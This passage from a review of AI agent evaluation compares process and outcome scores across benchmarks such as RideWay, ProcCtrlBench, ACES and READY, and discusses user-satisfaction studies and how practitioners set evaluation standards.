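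Liu and Han's data show how much a comparison can depend on whether it measures steps or cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took about the same number of steps, but Claude Code cost nearly twice as much because it sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, against 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

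Recovery scores also depend on the size of a step. An agent with a command line can look for a file in two places with one command. An agent that must look in each place separately will appear to make a mistake and then recover from it.

### A reference set by people

The ride-hailing benchmark RideWay reduces this problem by having people set the reference with the agents' own tools. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, wrote 58 tasks in Chinese, such as booking a ride to an airport with errands on the way. Three annotators played the support agent in each task, with the same tools and the same simulated customer that the agents would have. The median number of tool calls they made, and the median number of messages they sent, became the task's floors. An agent's score is then:

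score = success × 0.884^(extra tool calls) × 0.783^(extra messages)

Success is 1 or 0. Only calls and messages above the floors count as extra. A successful run with two extra calls and one extra message scores 0.884² × 0.783, or 0.61.

Han and colleagues fitted the two penalties to 320 votes in which annotators compared successful runs at the same task and chose the more efficient one, without seeing the counts. The penalty for an extra message was about twice the penalty for an extra tool call, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to just under 3. This ratio is roughly the exchange rate *w* from the refused cancellation, where asking for the reservation number was better than searching if *w* was below 3, so these annotators would probably have wanted the agent to ask.

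The score matched people's preference between two runs 78.7% of the time on tasks not used to fit it. It matched 90.6% of the time when the runs differed in messages, but only 50% of the time, the same as chance, when they differed only in tool calls. On nearly the same set of tool-call pairs, a second annotator agreed with the first 78% of the time, so the annotators weren't guessing. They could see whether an extra call had checked something useful, which a count of calls doesn't measure.

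Using the floor also means treating the median annotator's effort as the right amount, though the three annotators made 16, 19 and 24 calls on one task. An agent that needs half as many calls as the annotators gets the same score as one that matches them. The method assumes that people and agents make calls for the same reasons, but a person may remember an address that an agent looks up again.

Han and colleagues moved the floor up or down by one or two units in every task and refitted the penalties, and accuracy on the new tasks barely changed. This result was almost certain because both runs in a pair come from the same task. If both are above the floor, moving it changes their extra calls by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. The absolute score is much more sensitive. Raising a task's floor by one message increases the score of every successful run above it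 by 28% (1/0.783). The floor is therefore reasonably safe for comparing two runs at one task, but less so for claiming that an agent scored 0.6 overall or for comparing that figure with one from another benchmark.

RideWay excludes models that reason privately because their reasoning can't be compared with visible calls and messages. This keeps the scores comparable, but developers get no score for agents that plan before they act.

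### Converting logs to one format

*ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), first named ProcBench, is an attempt to compare coding agents whose logs look quite different. It converts each log into a list of events with the same fields, including the tool call, its result, any change outside the agent and the earlier step that the event depends on. Programs then search the events for 11 types of defect. Three concern the agent's context, such as outdated material left in it. Four concern tool use, such as duplicate steps and steps whose results no later step uses. Two concern the organisation of the workflow, and two concern the tools themselves.

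These programs' raw scores aren't comparable across defects. A score of 0.6 might nearly always indicate a real defect when the program is looking for duplicate steps, but only sometimes when it is looking for problems with the workflow. He, Jia and colleagues therefore calibrate the scores against human labels. If calibration works, about 70% of the findings with a stated risk of 70% are real. The gap between stated risk and actual frequency averaged 0.138, compared with 0.227 when the programs gave only a yes or no. Each agent then gets a scorecard, with a single summary number as a secondary result.

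Converting logs to a common format removes differences in how they are stored, so the same program can look for duplicate steps in logs from Claude Code and OpenCode even if the two store tool calls under different names. But conversion can't restore what a scaffold never recorded, such as private reasoning. It also doesn't make steps the same size, since a command that does five things is still one event unless someone splits it.

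Missing logs can also bias a comparison if they are more common on one side. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes ACES, an NVIDIA system that runs an agent on the same task with and without a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts. ACES converts logs to one format and uses rules of thumb to reconstruct events for agents that produce only plain text. In a later audit, the log was missing or beyond reconstruction in 4.7% of runs without the skill and 0.8% of runs with it.

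Some of the defects ProcCtrlBench counts also come more from the scaffold than from the model, such as an oversized set of standing instructions or similar tools with inconsistent interfaces. Any model run in that scaffold would have them, so it is fair to count them against the complete system but not against the model.

Three models each ran in two scaffolds, which allows a rough test of whether process scores depend on the scaffold more than outcome scores do. The table shows how much each model's scores dropped in OpenCode compared with its other scaffold.

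| Model | Moved from | Drop in outcome score | Drop in process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5 | Codex CLI | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | Claude Code | 0.012 | 0.025 |

The process scores fell by more than the outcome scores, but they also vary more among the 11 systems tested, from 0.648 to 0.742 compared with 0.712 to 0.768 for outcome. The drops are 21% to 30% of the range for outcome scores and 27% to 30% for process scores. Three pairs are too few to show whether process scores depend much more on the scaffold, but there is little sign that they do. The two kinds of score also ranked the systems almost identically, with only the fifth and sixth places differing in the published scores.

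He, Jia and colleagues report calibration for each group of defects but not for each agent, which limits comparisons between agents. If the programs overestimate the risk in one agent's logs and underestimate it in another's, the errors could cancel in the average and still distort the ranking.

### Two benchmarks with the same label

RideWay, ProcCtrlBench and ACES all score efficiency, but they measure different things. RideWay counts calls and messages beyond what people needed. ProcCtrlBench looks for wasteful patterns. ACES checks which skills the agent consulted and what share of its tool calls were productive. An agent that makes 20 useful calls where people made 10 could get full marks for productive calls in ACES, but RideWay's formula would give it 0.884^10, or 0.29.

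Xuan and colleagues propose describing a benchmark by the evidence it accepts and the procedure that turns this evidence into a judgment. By that standard, these three scores share little besides the name. Even if two benchmarks used the same rubric, a change of judge could matter, because the value of a process score depended heavily on the judge's size in the test-writing experiment.

Outcome scores have this problem too, since 70% on an easy benchmark isn't equivalent to 70% on a hard one, but researchers can do more about it. Hardy and colleagues pooled nine benchmarks to estimate how well each model does across all of them. They project that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The pooled estimates also agreed better than simple averages with rankings on four other benchmarks (average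 rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46), though three of those comparisons covered only six or seven models. Pooling makes sense because success means roughly the same thing on all nine benchmarks, that the agent did the task. An average of three unrelated efficiency scores would be harder to interpret.

### Weighting, gating and separate reporting

A benchmark that scores both outcome and process must decide whether to combine them. Suppose agent A has a success rate of 0.70 and a process score of 0.50, while agent B has 0.60 and 0.80. If process has weight α and success has the rest, the combined scores are:

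A: 0.70(1 − α) + 0.50α = 0.70 − 0.20α

B: 0.60(1 − α) + 0.80α = 0.60 + 0.20α

A and B score the same when α is 0.25. A scores higher below that value, and B scores higher above it. With equal weights, B leads 0.70 to 0.60.

The crossover also depends on the scale of the process score, which is often arbitrary. If a stricter rubric halved both process scores, to 0.25 and 0.40, the agents would change places at a weight of 0.40 instead. A weight of 0.30 would then favour A rather than B, as it did on the original scale, even though the agents had done nothing differently. Readers therefore can't tell how much process counts from the weight alone.

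Gating needs no weights, and it suits rules whose violation no amount of success can make up for, such as a ban on charging a customer without consent. But an agent's gated success rate can't be calculated from its average success and process scores alone. Suppose the process scores above are the shares of runs that pass the checks. Agent A's gated success rate could then be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.50, depending on how many of its successful runs also pass, and B's could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. Determining which agent scores higher requires the results of individual runs, and it may not be the one with the higher success rate, as with Kimi and Mistral in the retail tasks.

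RideWay gives failed runs a combined score of zero, however efficient they were, so an agent can't earn points by giving up quickly. But the combined score then largely repeats the success rate, and the two had a correlation of 0.959 on the same tasks.

Reporting the two scores separately lets readers choose how to weight them. It also shows when no weighting is needed because one agent is at least as good as the other on both. That isn't the case for A and B, so readers who want to rank them will have to choose a weight themselves.

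ACES reports both a combined score and an outcome-only score. The combined score gives equal weight to six metrics, a weighting that Kevin and colleagues call an "inspectable diagnostic default" and that users can change. The outcome-only score is the average of the two metrics that judge the result. Over 947 pairs of runs, adding a skill raised the combined score by 0.213 and the outcome-only score by 0.180.

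Some of the process metrics may be impossible to satisfy without the skill. One checks whether the agent read the skill's instructions, which an agent can't do if the experimenters have withheld them. That metric rose by 0.326, the largest increase among the six metrics. Part of the improvement in the combined score therefore comes from how the comparison was designed, so the outcome-only figure is better evidence that the skill helps.

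Equal weights also favor process, which gets two thirds of the total because only two of the six metrics judge the result. Splitting the weight evenly between process and result would reduce the combined gain to about 0.205. The difference is small here because both groups of metrics improved, but with two thirds of the weight on process, agent B would beat agent A by 0.73 to 0.57. ACES publishes every component, so readers can recalculate the scores with different weights.

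### What a single success figure compares

Reporting a process score separately from the success rate doesn't make success rates less comparable. Combining the two can, because the combined score depends on a weight, scale or gate that other benchmarks may not share. The objection that process scoring reduces comparability is therefore mainly a good argument against combined scores, and against ranking agents from different benchmarks by process scores that have the same name but measure different things.

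The usual reply is that a single success rate treats unlike runs as the same, and the evidence for that is strong. In RideWay, the model with the highest success rate, 87.4%, ranked tenth out of 24 when the ranking also counted extra calls and messages. Two others tied at 88.1% on one set of tasks but differed by 11 points in the efficiency of their successful runs. These differences matter to a customer who has to answer the same question three times. But they aren't evidence that process scores transfer well between benchmarks, and success rate can still be the only measure two benchmarks share, even if it leaves out something important.

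Some process metrics are also easier to compare across scaffolds than others. Step counts compare poorly unless the reference path uses the same tools. The number of messages a customer has to read is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on how the agent's tools divide the work. Checks for forbidden actions are also easier to compare when they are based on the action's effect, since an unauthorised refund is the same breach whether the agent issued it in one call or five. But an adherence rate depends on how many rules the benchmark has and how often its tasks give the agent a reason to break them, so 95% on one benchmark may be a worse record than 90% on another.

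## Studies of users and practitioners: whose idea of a good process is scored

Every adherence rate depends on rules that somebody chose, and critics of process scores call such choices contestable. Researchers can partly test how contestable they are by finding out who set a standard and asking the people it affects whether they agree with it.

### Where the standards come from

Process standards come from at least five sources: the law, an organisation's written policy, the user's instructions, professional custom and the benchmark designer's taste.

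Process criteria based on law depend least on personal preference. For example, CXBench marks an agent down for omitting a notice that an American bank must by law give its customer. People can still dispute whether the developers turned the regulation into the right check.

An agent has to follow its organisation's policy, even if customers object to the policy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), real people played the customers in τ-bench, and one asked "why can't you just waive the fees". That complaint may be a reason for the company to reconsider its fees, but an agent shouldn't be marked down for applying them.

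When the standard is the user's own instruction, the user both sets it and is affected by it, so there is little to dispute once the user has stated it. But users leave a lot unsaid. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes people who asked a web agent to buy toothpaste and mentioned a brand only after they saw what the agent was choosing. An evaluator who scored the run against the original request would pass an agent that bought a brand the user didn't want.

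Professional custom is firmer when the profession has written it down. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that audit hospital records. In one task, the agent must decide whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It must apply the KDIGO criteria, a published clinical standard that relies on creatinine levels. Software maintainers have no such document for deciding whether a patch is good enough, and METR's reviewers often disagreed with their own projects' earlier decisions.

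Designers have to fill the remaining gaps themselves. Guo and colleagues trained models to decide, at each step of a web task, whether the agent should continue or ask the user. They scored the timing against the moment when the user had actually stepped in. For a model that asks one unnecessary question *d* steps too early, the score is:

score = S(hit − α*d*²) / S(1)

"Hit" is 1 if the model also asks at the right moment and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets the penalty for asking early. S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model that never asks has no penalty and no hit, so it scores S(0)/S(1), or about 0.68.

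Suppose another model asks two steps early and again at the right moment. With α at 0.2, the value Guo and colleagues chose, it scores 0.75, higher than the silent model. With α at 0.5 it scores 0.37, lower than the silent model. The two score the same at α = 0.25. Guo and colleagues report that the measure behaves consistently for values from 0.1 to 0.5, which is reassuring about the models they tested. But whether an unnecessary question is worse than silence depends on how much the user minds the interruption, and α has to be set before anyone has asked the user.

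### Satisfaction and task success

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to talk with an agent built on GPT-5.2, with three conversations for each of τ-bench's 165 tasks. Afterwards, the participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They also rated its efficiency, the number of questions it asked and whether they would use it again.

The customers judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the benchmark's check to be successful. Of the runs that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they considered at most 67% successful. They were therefore no more likely to report success when a run passed. They also rated the interaction almost the same for passed and failed runs.

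Correct refusals explain part of this. An agent that properly refuses a forbidden cancellation passes, but the customer can answer that the task wasn't completed because of a policy issue. Of the runs with that answer, 81% had passed. Customers may also overlook mistakes in the company's records, and some τ-bench tasks have faulty graders. The customers were also role-playing, with no money or travel plans at stake.

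The study is good evidence that customers and the grader apply different standards. It can't show which standard is right, since a customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids has good reason to be satisfied. The same limit applies to any survey of this kind. Even if most customers object to a rule, the company may still have good grounds for it.

A model judge is a poor substitute for asking customers. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations more favourably than the participants did, and it rated how human the agent seemed higher by 55% of the scale.

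Ratings from people doing their own work are also hard to predict. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users of the coding agent OpenHands. Users gave star ratings in 1,747 of them. Three model judges that read the full sessions predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.23. Ratings were only slightly higher when the agent pushed code to the project's repository (a correlation of 0.12), although a push is one sign that the work was finished.

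Chen and colleagues also randomly assigned sessions to different versions of the agent. Changing the model shifted satisfaction by 5.9% in one comparison and 7.8% in another, while showing users the agent's plan raised it by 3.1%. They suggest that users care less about how the agent reaches a goal than about the quality of the finished work. But the experiment doesn't separate the two, because a different model communicates differently as well as writing different code. The agent was also 12.8% more likely to misunderstand the user without the plan, so planning may have improved the work too.

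Benchmark results did not reliably predict which model these users preferred. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users rated Claude higher on four of the seven matching kinds of task. The differences in benchmark scores and in user ratings had a correlation of −0.18, compared with 0.66 for an earlier pair of models. Each correlation is based on only seven points, and the 95% intervals are wide (about −0.8 to 0.7 for the first and −0.2 to 0.9 for the second), so we can't tell from these two correlations whether users are more satisfied with models that do better on benchmarks.

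Even task success can depend on who the customer is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people try 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of runs with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among younger adults, differences between the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not significant.

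This matters for process scores because most benchmarks of this kind use simulated customers. Success rates with simulated customers differed from those with real ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group of Americans and 20.3 points for the second. A designer who uses simulated conversations to decide how much an agent should explain or how often it should ask questions may set a standard that suits some customers much better than others.

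### Questions and progress reports

People tend to like being asked what they want. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether being asked also helps them, using an assistant that recommended plans but didn't carry them out. Each of 180 people made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week delivery when the lock had to be installed within a week.

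| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who were asked questions reported being more satisfied with the assistant and were more willing to accept its answers, whether or not they were correct. People accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones, by 22 points without questions and 24 points with them, so they were about equally good at telling the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was probably deserved, because answers that followed questions matched the preferences people had just given, while answers without questions matched people's preferences only by chance.

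But people also seem to have been less likely to notice faults in matters they had discussed with the assistant. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else.

Whether the questions are worth asking therefore depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose one answer in ten is faulty and people behave as they did in the experiment. For every 100 answers, the questions would lead people to accept 13.5 more correct ones and 1.3 more faulty ones. That is worthwhile when choosing earbuds, but perhaps not when signing a lease. In both cases, the questions would score better on a satisfaction survey.

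Reports on work in progress raise a similar problem. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 people used an agent with and without an extra panel to engage them while it worked. With the panel, the median rating on a seven-point scale rose from 3.5 to 5 for feeling involved and from 2 to 5 for making progress on the task during the wait. The rating for understanding what the AI was doing rose only from 4.5 to 5, which could be chance, though an experiment with 16 people could easily have missed a modest gain. Still, a company that wants progress reports to help users catch errors shouldn't judge those reports by whether users say they feel involved.

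People also disagree about how much an agent should tell them. The interview codes in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) include both liking and disliking a continuous stream of text, as well as a belief that the agent's communication delays the task. A communication score that always rewards more updates would penalise an agent for doing what some of these users want.

### Speed and control

How fast an agent should respond depends heavily on its job. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Of 53 systems in use or on trial, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. Only five of the 20 teams needed an immediate response, among them teams building voice agents. Other teams' agents prepared requests for insurance approval or helped engineers investigate faults, and a delay of a few minutes was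 still far quicker than waiting for a person. A benchmark that deducts points for every second would judge these agents by a standard suited to voice calls.

In 68% of these builders' systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The developers chose this limit largely for reliability, so it isn't evidence that users like being consulted so often. The survey also records what builders thought their users would tolerate, which may differ from what the users would say.

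Guo and colleagues observed 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could interrupt at any time. The participants took over for 21.6% of the steps in tasks the researchers set and 16.1% in tasks they chose themselves. The researchers sorted them into four groups: those who hardly ever stepped in, those who intervened late and then finished the job themselves, those who intervened often throughout, and those who made brief corrections and handed control back.

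The number four is only weakly supported, because the sorting method produces as many groups as the researchers request and there were only 20 people to sort. There is much better evidence that people differ in how they supervise an agent. When Guo and colleagues gave web agents a model that predicts when the user is likely to step in, users rated the agents 36.8% more useful. This suggests scoring an agent's autonomy by how well it suits the individual user. A fixed target, such as one question per task, would mean too many questions for some of these people and too few for others.

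### What builders measure

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, reviewed 64 benchmarks for agents that operate computers or robots and sorted them by what they report:

| Type | What it reports | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | The final result | 24 |
| Outcome-augmented | Also progress, efficiency, cost or broken constraints | 25 |
| Process-diagnostic | At least one measure tied to a particular ability | 15 |

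Of the 64 benchmarks in the review, 40 report something besides the final result, but only 15 report anything that helps locate the cause of a failure. Just three explicitly test whether the agent can tell if its own action worked, which it must do before it can recover from an error. The sample was hand-picked, so these shares don't describe the whole field. The review also uses its own division of an agent's work into perceiving, anticipating, planning, acting and verifying, and a different division could change which benchmarks count as diagnostic.

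Companies often have less formal standards than benchmark designers. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 companies that make AI products. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 17 had little confidence that updating the model improved their product. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test tasks and relied instead on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring. Among the builders who answered a survey question about methods, 74% had people check the agent's work, and 52% used a model judge.

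Users are only one source of the criteria that teams write. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, reports that teams draw on their own observations, sessions with users, discussions with stakeholders and advice from experts. When practitioners distrusted their metrics, they kept the few they could act on. This is sensible for running a project, but it can favour a fault that is easy to fix over one that bothers users more.

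Some companies score agents' work on a large scale before confirming that people agree with the scores. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that investigates failures on a cloud platform and completes hundreds of runs a day. A model judge can score every run against a rubric, but nobody has labelled the individual steps as good or bad, and the comparison with human labels is still under way. The scores may help engineers find runs worth reading, but until that comparison is finished, they are weak evidence of how well the agent works.

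In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, three Microsoft employees, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), argue that companies often draw conclusions that go beyond what they measured. Their position paper is based on experience and twelve illustrative kinds of product, so it can't show how common the problem is. But its refund example shows why a general-purpose process score is hard to build. A company's accounts can confirm that an agent issued a refund, but not that the refund was authorised. To check that, an evaluator has to know who the customer is, what the agent was allowed to do and what the company's policy says, all of which vary by product.

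Palia and colleagues recommend tying each evaluation to one claim and one decision, and naming the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty. People who disagreed with an evaluation's standard would then know whom to ask for a justification, though this wouldn't improve a bad standard.

### A separate rule for each workflow

READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues tested on hospital audits, defines good work separately for each workflow. The evaluator first measures several things about a run, such as whether the answer is correct and whether the cited evidence supports it. A rule fixed in advance then combines these measurements into a single verdict, success or failure. The rule can require certain steps as well as the right answer, so a run that skips a required step can fail even if its answer is correct. READY then searches for the cheapest arrangement of human review that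 reaches a required success rate, and tests that arrangement on new cases.

Sixteen agents were tested on 750 audits. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of them and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits to reach 76% reliability, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

Each agent states how confident it is in its answers. If an agent is less confident when it is wrong, reviewers can find the wrong answers more quickly. A hospital therefore has a practical reason to score how well an agent reports its uncertainty, regardless of how people prefer agents to communicate.

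But someone still has to write the rule, and one hospital might require every audit to cite its evidence while another requires only the right answer. Reviewers could use READY to compare two agents under either rule, but a reliability of 76% wouldn't mean the same thing at both hospitals.
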